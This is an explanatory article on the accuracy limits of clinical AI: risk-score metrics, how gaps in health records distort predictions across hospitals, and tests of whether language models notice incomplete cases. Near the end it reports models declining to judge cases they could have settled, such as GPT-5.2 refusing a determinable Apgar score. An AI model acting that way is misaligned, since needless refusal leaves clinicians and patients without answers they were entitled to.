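# Safety and reliability limits of AI in clinical medicine

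## What is clinical AI, and how is its accuracy measured?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates a patient's health status or risks, or recommends care, using a model trained on data from earlier patients or on medical text. Hospitals and doctors use it to spot illness early, read scans, and choose tests and treatments. Most of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians patient-specific advice, such as an alert or a suggested diagnosis, and leaves the decision to them. A few systems issue results that no clinician checks.

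The three main kinds of clinical AI are risk scores, image readers and language models. They differ in their inputs, their outputs and who acts on those outputs.

### Risk scores, image readers and language models

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. One well-known model, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic record software, offers it to hospitals. The model calculates the score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, and updates it as new entries arrive. When the score crosses a threshold set by the hospital, a nurse or doctor sees an alert and decides whether to examine the patient, order blood tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert without acting.

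Image readers analyse scans, photographs or slides. BriefCase-Triage, from the company Aidoc, checks scans for signs of an emergency and notifies the radiologist, who can then open a suspicious scan ahead of its turn. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a false alarm takes up some time and attention, while a missed finding leaves an urgent scan waiting in the ordinary queue. Other image readers help the radiologist interpret the images. Hologic's Genius AI Detection 2.0, for example, marks suspicious areas on breast images for the radiologist to judge.

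LumineticsCore is among the most autonomous clinical AI systems. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software recommends either sending the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year. No specialist reviews the photographs first. If the software misses eye disease, it may go undetected until the next test a year later.

Language models are trained on text and answer questions in words. OpenEvidence is the leading example among American clinicians. A doctor describes a patient and asks what to do, and the service composes an answer from medical literature, some of it licensed from leading journals. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), the service requires the identity number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, and it is free because drug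 and device companies pay for advertisements. Only the clinician who asked sees the answer. Nothing happens to the patient until that clinician writes an order or gives advice, and the hospital may never learn that anyone consulted the service.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has proposed a way to rank such arrangements by risk. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers generative AI, which includes language models, but the ranking also fits the other two kinds. According to Mondaq's summary, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the risk depends on how much the system does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause. On the first scale, a health risk score that only provides information is at the low end, and software that prescribes a drug without a clinician is at the high end.

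### How widely doctors use them

In the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered a question about AI use in January and February 2026 had brought at least one use of AI into their practice. The AMA's announcement of the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The question covered every sort of AI, including software for billing codes and translation. In the same survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

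That survey has no separate figure for language models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of American physicians use them, but 66% is also the AMA's 2024 figure for awareness or use of any AI, and it includes 18% who were unsure what their practice offered. The paper's figure is probably the AMA's, in which case it overstates the use of language models in 2024 and is little evidence of their use in 2026.

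Logs of actual use are more reliable evidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis in the medical journal JAMA, published in October 2026, of OpenEvidence's records. The number of physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners using the platform each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, used the platform at some point during that period. It also reports that the average active user submitted 39.5 queries in June 2026, which makes about 28 million queries that month.

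Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of the physicians' queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of all their queries, and diagnosis 13.9%. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is presumably less likely to notice a wrong answer. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but did not fund the study. The logs cover only one product, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all doctors use any language model.

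The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI-based medical devices. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine for 154. Mesko found no authorised device that runs on a language model, the fastest-growing kind of clinical AI. The list may also omit other devices. On its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the FDA says it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and does not claim that the list is comprehensive. The list also doesn't show how widely each device is used.

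### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a hospital runs a risk score on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition and 900 do not. The software flags some of the patients, and four measures describe how well it does this.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Among 100 such patients, a system with 80% sensitivity flags 80 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged. Among 900 such patients, a system with 90% specificity leaves 810 unflagged and raises false alarms for 90.

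A doctor looking at an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The system raised 170 alerts and 80 were right, so its positive predictive value is 47%. More than half of its alerts are wrong, even though its sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

Plain accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is the least useful of the four measures. Here it is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. Software that never raised an alert would miss every ill patient but still score 90%, because 900 of the patients are healthy.

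Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its alerts are right. This is one reason a figure from one hospital may not carry over to another. Sensitivity and specificity can also change because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or practices a model was trained on and those present where it is used.

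### Moving the alert threshold

Most risk scores are numbers between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the alert threshold, the value above which the software raises an alert. The model's sensitivity depends on this threshold. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows are invented figures for the same model at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients caught | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
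|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 95 | 5 | 270 | 26% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| High | 50% | 98% | 50 | 50 | 18 | 74% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more ill patients but adds 72 false alarms, or 2.4 for each extra patient. Lowering it from middle to low catches 15 more but adds 180 false alarms, or 12 for each. The hospital, not the model, has to decide whether the second step is worth taking, which depends on whether a missed patient is more than twelve times as bad as a false alarm. The step is probably worth taking for a deadly condition with a cheap follow-up test. It may well not be if the follow-up is an operation, or if nurses already get so many alerts that they have stopped reading them.

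Because sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the condition has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. In the example above, plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for the three thresholds and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.91. The 100 ill and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the ill patient has the higher score in roughly 82,000 of them.

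AUROC is useful for comparing models but doesn't measure how many alerts a ward will receive. It averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no hospital would tolerate. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every patient's predicted risk leaves it unchanged.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If its predicted risks are all half the true values, a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will fail to treat patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. Calibration therefore matters most when clinicians weigh the predicted risk itself against the risks of treatment.

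Language models are harder to score this way because a written answer may contain ten recommendations, some good and some bad. Wu and colleagues adapt the same ideas to such answers. In their version, precision, which corresponds to positive predictive value, is the share of a model's recommended actions that experts consider appropriate. Recall, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the share of the necessary actions that the model recommended. Both measures give more weight to errors with worse consequences.

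Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test questions. Language models now score near the ceiling on the standard tests of medical knowledge, but exam questions normally supply every fact needed for the answer, and a hurried doctor's query may not. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) object in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built their own test from 620 queries that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence.

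### Why an accurate system can still be unsafe

All of these measures except the weighted ones give every error equal weight. The risk score's sensitivity is 80% whether the 20 ill patients it missed were mild cases who would have recovered anyway or the 20 who were deteriorating fastest.

Errors can also be divided into commission and omission. An error of commission is recommending or doing something harmful or inappropriate, and an error of omission is failing to recommend or do something the patient needs. For an uncomplicated urinary infection, for example, recommending opioids would be an error of commission, and leaving out first-line antibiotics would be an error of omission. Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark to measure both, using 100 cases adapted from real written consultations between doctors and specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long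 list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or less counts as a commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or more counts as an omission. Errors involving actions at either end of the scale could cause severe harm, but they count as severe only if all three raters agreed.

Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for a reader to catch than bad recommendations because there is nothing on the page to question. That proportion may be somewhat inflated, because the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer had implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect a consultation to cover. For comparison, doing nothing carried potential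 for severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any system tested.

The harm in those results is only potential, since no patient received the advice. Advice harms a patient only if it leads someone to act or to hold back. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, asked a chatbot whether the return electrode for electrosurgery, in which surgeons cut tissue with an electric current, could be placed over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could burn a patient. ECRI's test involved no patient, but in an operating theatre the outcome would have depended on whether a nurse or surgeon recognised the mistake and said so.

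A missing alert can also harm a patient by changing what the doctor does. When the software misses a case, a doctor who was already worried about the patient may relax because no alert has appeared. This is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to be reassured by the lack of an alert, when one's own judgement would have been right. If the doctor orders the tests anyway, the same software error does not harm the patient.

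Even correct advice helps a patient only if it affects a decision about their care. A sepsis alert that arrives after the doctor has started antibiotics counts as a success in the sensitivity figure but does nothing for the patient. Finding out whether a system helps requires following patients and recording what happens to them, which is rarely done. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

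## What happens when a risk score meets a record with gaps?

A risk score takes a fixed list of inputs, and few patients have all of them on record. Doctors order tests to treat patients, so they leave out those they see no reason for. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes the result at a university hospital, where testing becomes more frequent as disease gets more severe and routine panels rarely cover all 39 substances that the paper's model uses.

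Some results arrive late. A blood culture can take several days to confirm an infection, so a score calculated in the patient's first hours can't include the result.

Records also have gaps because patients get care elsewhere. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Federal data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the provider finding out. This kind of gap is hard to notice because the record has no blank in it, so these patients look the same as unvaccinated ones.

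### Rubin's three mechanisms

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted gaps by what makes a value go missing, and researchers still use his terms.

A value is missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.

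The term "missing at random" is confusing. It means that the chance of a value being missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose doctors measure lactate, a blood chemical that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, in everyone with low blood pressure and in one in ten of the other patients. Sicker patients then get more tests, but once a patient's blood pressure is known, the absence of a lactate result gives no further information about their lactate level.

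A value is "missing not at random" if the chance of a gap depends on the value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. For instance, some patients are too breathless to finish a lung-function test, so the missing results are disproportionately bad.

The same gap can fall into different statistical categories when a model is trained and when it is used. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. An injured patient may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer suggests a higher chance of injury. The training data include the outcome, so a statistician can allow for this link, but in the emergency department the doctor doesn't yet know the outcome. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025)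 therefore classes this sort of gap as missing at random during training and missing not at random at the bedside.

### When the gap is a clue

The brain-injury case is an example of informative missingness, where the absence of a measurement is itself information about the patient. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which examined the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, merely having had the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests they were more likely to, and these were mostly tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

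The timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result did. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Few healthy people have blood taken at 4 am. Timing did better than the result in 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on a prediction from age, sex and race.

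That finding has limits. Agniel and colleagues looked at one kind of test at a time, and a score with dozens of inputs would probably gain less from timing. They also had no dates of death, only a flag for whether a patient had died, which came mainly from matching patients to a federal death file. Test results also mattered, since for 127 of the 210 tests with two consecutive measurements, timing and result together were more predictive than either one alone.

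*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) raises the concern that a score that draws on testing patterns may only reflect a suspicion the clinician has already acted on. For example, the score might rise because a doctor who was already worried about the patient ordered a lactate test.

### A worked example with lactate

Suppose the training hospital has 1,000 patients. Its doctors measure lactate in the 200 who worry them, and 60 of those patients die. Of the other 800, 16 die. A model trained on these records estimates a 2% risk of death for a patient with no lactate measurement, which is correct at this hospital because its doctors are good at picking out the sick.

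A second hospital has identical patients but measures lactate in 100 chosen at random. The 900 unmeasured patients therefore have the overall average risk of 7.6%. The model predicts 18 deaths among them, but about 68 occur.

| Group | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, measured | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Training hospital, unmeasured | 800 | 16 | 16 |
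| Second hospital, measured | 100 | 30 | about 8 |
| Second hospital, unmeasured | 900 | 18 | about 68 |

The model in this table uses only whether the patient had a lactate test. Its AUROC is 0.82 at the training hospital but 0.5, no better than chance, at the second hospital. If the second hospital set its alert threshold at 5%, none of the 900 unmeasured patients would trigger an alert. A real score would also use the lactate value, pulse and blood pressure, so its error would be smaller.

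Ignoring the gap can also make predictions inaccurate. A model that gave every unmeasured patient the average risk of 7.6% would be right at the second hospital, but at the training hospital it would predict 61 deaths among the 800 unmeasured patients, when 16 died.

Catoire and colleagues state this choice formally, using Y for the outcome, X for the recorded values and M for the pattern of gaps. A model can target Pr(Y | X), the risk given the recorded values, or Pr(Y | X, M), the risk given both those values and the pattern of gaps. For an unmeasured patient at the training hospital, these are 7.6% and 2%. When the two differ, a model can get at most one of them right. With enough data, a model can learn Pr(Y | X, M) under any of Rubin's mechanisms, even missing not at random. This guarantee only covers new patients whose gaps arise the way they did in training, so it doesn't cover patients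 at the second hospital, where gaps arise differently.

### Ways to fill a gap, and how each goes wrong

Most models need a number in every field, so developers use imputation, which means filling a missing value with an estimate.

The easiest way to fill a gap is to carry forward the patient's last value. If lactate was normal at 8 am and the patient collapses at noon, the model still gets the 8 am figure until someone repeats the test. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how stale data affected several versions of a model that predicts death in intensive care. Deleting the latest 12 hours of measurements hurt every version's performance more than deleting the same number of measurements at random.

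Filling a gap with a normal value treats a missing test as a sign that nothing was wrong. That is reasonable where doctors test whenever they are worried. It fails for a patient whose result is still in the laboratory, or who had the test at another hospital. Software makes the same type of error when it counts everyone without a vaccination record as unvaccinated.

Filling gaps with the mean or median makes patients with missing values look average. *A machine learning-based risk prediction model for early preterm birth* (2026) used the training-set median to replace the roughly 49% of cholesterol and related measurements that were missing. For those measurements, about half the women therefore have identical values in the model, whether their true levels are high or low.

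A filled-in value can also accidentally reveal that a measurement was missing. *MIASurviveMTP* (2025) predicts survival after massive blood transfusion. Its developers didn't tell the model which values were missing, because they feared it would fail unnoticed at hospitals with other charting habits. They then realised that the model might recognise the filled-in heights, weights and temperatures anyway. A missing weight could itself be a sign of heavy bleeding, since staff presumably don't stop to weigh a patient in that state. When the developers refilled the gaps with random values, the AUROC for massive transfusion dropped slightly, to 0.870 at admission and 0.929 four hours later, so most of the model's accuracy didn't depend on recognising filled-in values.

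Multiple imputation is more careful than filling in a single guess because it keeps the uncertainty about the missing value. A statistician uses the patient's other data to draw several plausible values for the missing lactate, fits the model to each completed dataset and combines the results. The method normally assumes that values are missing at random. If doctors ordered lactate because of something they saw and never wrote down, that assumption fails, and the values filled in for unmeasured patients would be too high.

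A missing-value indicator is an extra yes-or-no input that records whether the hospital measured the value. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested it in a model for bloodstream infections from central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. Indicators generally gave better ranking and calibration than the imputation methods, and took the least time to apply. According to the same paper, this advantage could easily disappear if managers began to require nurses to tick a box for every routine check, because a tick would no longer mean that a nurse was concerned.

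Some models accept gaps directly. Many programs built from decision trees, for example, send every patient without a lactate result down whichever branch best fitted the training patients, so they can still give an estimate. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* (2026) compared such models with PREDICT v3, a breast-cancer calculator that gives no estimate when a required input is missing, as happened for about a quarter of the patients in one trial. But the tree's branch encodes the training hospital's testing habits just as an indicator does, so the tree would make the same mistake at the second hospital. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) makes this criticism of gap-tolerant models in general.

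### Gaps in training and gaps at the bedside

A doctor using a risk score wants an immediate answer about one patient whose outcome is unknown, while the developers who trained the score had months to work on thousands of records and knew each patient's outcome.

Multiple imputation is the hardest gap-filling method to carry over from training to the clinic. When statisticians use it to train a model, they should include the outcome among the variables used to estimate missing values, because a patient who died probably had a higher lactate than one who went home. A new patient's outcome is still unknown, so the clinic can't include it. Estimating that patient's missing values may also require the original imputation models or data, which the hospital often lacks. Many developers train with multiple imputation, and clinics then fill the gaps with a simpler method.

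Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for training and 100,000 for testing, and removed 10%, 20% or 50% of the values of one input under different missingness mechanisms. For models that clinicians would use only on complete records, multiple imputation that included the outcome worked well in both training and testing, except when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. For models that clinicians would use on incomplete records, the only approach that worked consistently was to handle gaps the same way in training, testing and clinical use.

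Researchers commonly test a model with multiple imputation and then use it with average values in the gaps. In the simulation, this gave a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy. Multiple imputation estimates how the model would perform if nothing were missing, but clinics use it on records with gaps. QRISK, a British score for heart disease and stroke, has a related mismatch. Its developers trained it with multiple imputation, but clinics run it with averages in the gaps. Tsvetanova and colleagues think such tools would ideally have two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete records.

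They also checked the results on 6,600 real lung-surgery patients, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Multiple imputation and regression imputation, which fills each gap with a single prediction from the patient's other data, gave similar estimates of accuracy. Filling gaps with averages or dropping incomplete records gave quite different estimates. The registry had already removed every variable with more than 20% missing, so messier data might show larger differences. The simulation had only two inputs and used simple regression models, and none of the models were put into use.

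*Overcoming Missing Data* (2025) reviewed 51 studies of models that predict heart disease in people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers reported missing data during development in 40 of the studies, but they dealt with it less often during external validation and when the models were in use.

### How much accuracy is lost

*Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development* (2025) reports tests of models that predict liver cancer in people with chronic hepatitis B, using patients from outside the training data. One model's sensitivity was 83% on complete records and 63% when the researchers included records with up to four missing inputs. The size of this fall is very uncertain because there were few cancers among the complete records, and the 95% confidence interval for the 83% runs from 54% to 100%. Cancer may also have been harder to predict in patients with incomplete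 records for reasons other than the missing inputs.

Pike separates the effect of testing habits from other differences between hospitals. He trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients at one American hospital, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. All had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. The first of three versions of the model used mainly the latest values. The second added trajectories (how the values had changed over the 48 hours), and the third also added observation patterns (when and how often staff took each measurement).

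| Information used | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved predictions everywhere. Observation patterns helped where the models were developed but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and they made predictions slightly worse when Pike weighted each hospital equally. The harm was modest. Between the two tests, AUROC fell by 0.051 for the trajectory model and by 0.058 for the fullest model, so most of the loss came from something other than observation patterns. Testing habits at real hospitals probably differ less than those at the two hospitals in the lactate example.

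Pike cites two other 2026 studies with similar findings. Yamamoto and colleagues found that observation patterns made models of death from sepsis transfer less well, and Zou and colleagues found that these patterns added little to predictions of kidney injury. The sepsis study used two of the same databases as Pike, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

Larger changes did more harm. Pike also trained models on many hospitals and tested them on others, after deleting some of the test patients' measurements. The table below shows how adding observation patterns changed log loss, a penalty that is largest when a model confidently predicts the wrong outcome. Figures are in thousandths, and negative numbers mean better predictions. For comparison, adding trajectories to the latest values reduced log loss by about 14 thousandths at the 204 hospitals.

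| Test records | Model unchanged | Retrained on similar records | Recalibrated on similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4.0 | – | – |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.7 | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| A quarter kept | +5.0 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| Last 12 hours deleted | +18.0 | – | +7.8 |

Using observation patterns helped slightly when the records were fuller, but clearly hurt performance as more measurements were deleted. These deletions were artificial, though, and real staff don't skip measurements at random.

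### Which remedies held up

Retraining on records with similar gaps worked best in Pike's tests, restoring the whole benefit of observation patterns. But the retrained models did worse on complete records, so a hospital with both kinds of record would have to choose which kind its model should handle better. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without rebuilding the model, takes less work. It recovered part of the benefit when half the measurements were missing, but wasn't enough when the latest 12 hours of measurements were missing.

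Training on many hospitals also helped. Models trained on the multi-hospital data kept the benefit of observation patterns at hospitals outside the training data, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Adding more patients from the single hospital didn't achieve this, which suggests that variety matters more than volume, although the databases differ in other ways too. Variety doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model trained on both hospitals in the lactate example would learn a 5% risk for unmeasured patients. Unless other inputs helped it distinguish the hospitals, it would predict 45 deaths at the second hospital instead of 68, and 40 at the training hospital instead of 16.

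Another approach is to deliberately delete values during training, so that the model learns to make predictions without them. *SHIFT* (2026) does this for survival predictions from genomic data and reports better performance across institutions, even for groups of patients with no missing data. But *MIRRAMS* (2025), which trains models to withstand unfamiliar patterns of missing data, acknowledges that performance suffers if the simulated gaps differ too much from the real ones.

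Zhou and colleagues prove that if indicators show the model which values are missing, and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on fully recorded information, the best predictor is the same at both sites even when the rate of missing data changes. Without indicators, a model can do worse at the new site than guessing the average. The lactate example violates the condition on gaps, because doctors at the training hospital ordered the test in response to worries that never reached the record. Indicators are therefore safest when the gaps reveal little about the patient beyond what is already recorded.

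Correcting for gaps can also appear to work better across a group of hospitals than it does within each one. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals. Its method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival or both) that should include the true one 90% of the time. The cut-off for including an outcome was set separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. With all test hospitals pooled, the worst group's deviation from the 90% target fell from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for one of three models, and by less for the other two. When hospitals were assessed one at a time, the gain shrank for all three models, and one model got worse. In the pooled figures, hospitals where the sets included the true outcome too rarely had been offset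 by hospitals where they included it too often.

Before it switches a score on, a hospital can at least compare its own measurement rates with those in the training data, even without outcome data. In the lactate example, it would find that 10% of patients were measured instead of 20%, a clear warning. But this check only detects a change in how many patients get the test, not which patients. If the second hospital had measured lactate in a random 200 patients, the rates would have matched, and the model would still have predicted 16 deaths among the unmeasured patients when about 61 occurred.

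## Do language models notice that a case is incomplete?

A hospital using a risk score can at least count the empty fields. A language model accepts whatever the doctor types, so if the doctor doesn't mention the patient's kidney function, no field is left empty. The model has to detect that the fact is missing and determine whether it matters.

If a case is incomplete but no possible value of the missing facts could change the answer, the model should decide. For example, a man with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes) who has already had a stroke is at high risk of another, whether or not he has diabetes. If a missing fact could change the answer and somebody can supply it, the model should ask. If nobody can supply it in time, or the decision depends on examining the patient, the model should hand the case over to a clinician.

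A model can hurt patients by deciding too soon and recommending the wrong treatment, or by asking for facts it doesn't need, which delays treatment and prompts unnecessary tests.

### The 80% failure rate

According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, all 21 language models in a study failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, which doctors draw up while most of the facts are still missing. The same models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

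*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, and each stage had select-all-that-apply questions on the differential diagnosis, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Every model went through each case three times. One medical student graded each answer against the manual's key.

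The headline overstates these results. Rao and colleagues report that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%, not that every model's did. They also counted any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure, so a list failed if it left out one of five correct diseases or if it included all five plus an extra one.

That rule produces high failure rates even for fairly good answers. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right on only about 20% of questions and fails the other 80%. The study's ordinary accuracy measure, which appears to give partial credit, ranged from 81% to 90% across models for all question types combined. On that measure, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates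 suggest.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate doesn't show this, because it doesn't distinguish lists that are too short from lists that are too long. The researchers switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, which probably lowered the scores. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

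No doctors took the test, so a low score doesn't show that a doctor would have done better. Doctors might well have failed it often too. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) used a more lenient rule, under which a list of ten diagnoses passed if it contained the right disease. On difficult published cases, its model, which is now old, passed 59.1% of the time, and clinicians working without assistance passed 33.6%.

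Answer keys can also be too narrow. *MedUPS* (2026) tested models on published reports of uncommon cases, and accuracy was 58.7% on questions about what to do next. A language model classified about three quarters of the failures on those questions as disagreements over which of several defensible steps to take first, and none as clinical errors. That breakdown is probably too generous, because the model was instructed to give the benefit of the doubt and no clinician checked the results.

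A more basic limitation of the study is that the models received the next batch of facts whatever they had answered, so they never had to recognise that something was missing.

### Cases that can be settled despite a gap

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice missing information. The researchers used 16 scoring systems in which doctors add up points from a short checklist, and a physician wrote 94 cases, some with items missing. Eight models had to say whether each patient met a criterion or answer "unable to determine." The researchers tested each model only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly, so its mistakes can't be explained by not knowing the rules.

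One of the systems, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Take a 65-year-old man with a previous stroke, whose case description doesn't mention heart failure, diabetes or a history of high blood pressure:

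1. The stroke gives 2 points and his age gives none, so his lowest possible score is 2.
2. The three unknown items could add up to 3 points, so his highest possible score is 5.
3. Every score from 2 to 5 is at or above the threshold, so he is at high risk and the model should decide.

(Watanabe and colleagues give the range as 3 to 5, apparently a slip, but the answer is the same.)

If the description leaves out the stroke, the known items give 0 points and the unknown ones could add as many as 5. The total could fall on either side of the threshold, so the right answer is "unable to determine". In practice, the best next step would be to ask whether the patient has had a stroke. A yes would settle the case, while a no would leave a range of 0 to 3, and more questions would be needed.

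If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest possible scores and T is the threshold, a case is settled when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. Otherwise, the missing facts could change the answer.

The table below pools the eight models' results. The first prompt asked only for a judgement, and the second also told the model to think step by step. The third added a strong warning to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

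| Prompt | Correct on complete cases | Correct on incomplete cases that can be settled | Correct on incomplete cases that can't be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step with warning | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The models were nearly perfect when nothing was missing. When the missing facts could change the answer, they still gave a definite judgement about half the time. The warning made this less common, but it also made some models decline to judge cases they could have settled. Llama 4 Maverick's score, for instance, rose from 64% with the first prompt to 86% with the third on cases that can't be settled, but fell from 81% to 62% on cases that can. The warning seems to have made the model more cautious overall without making it better at distinguishing the two kinds of case.

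With the step-by-step prompt, the models gave 125 wrong answers. Watanabe and colleagues give the total as 333 responses, but their item counts add up to 666, so the error rate was about 19%, not 38%. In 102 of the wrong answers, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items, much as imputation fills in missing inputs to a risk score.

One of these errors concerned a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas. The severity score has eight items worth one point each, and 3 points means severe disease. His four known items gave 0 points, and calcium, urea, albumin and an enzyme were missing, so his score could have been anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed all four missing results and correctly worked out that three of them would have to be abnormal for the disease to be severe. It rated this as unlikely and answered that the disease was not severe, although a blood test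 could have settled the question.

Another 18 errors came from treating any missing detail as a reason to refuse or to assume the worst. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a newborn's Apgar score, a quick check of a baby's condition, was normal (7 or more). The description gave 7 points and left out muscle tone, which can only add points, so the score was normal. GPT-5.2 answered that it couldn't determine the score.

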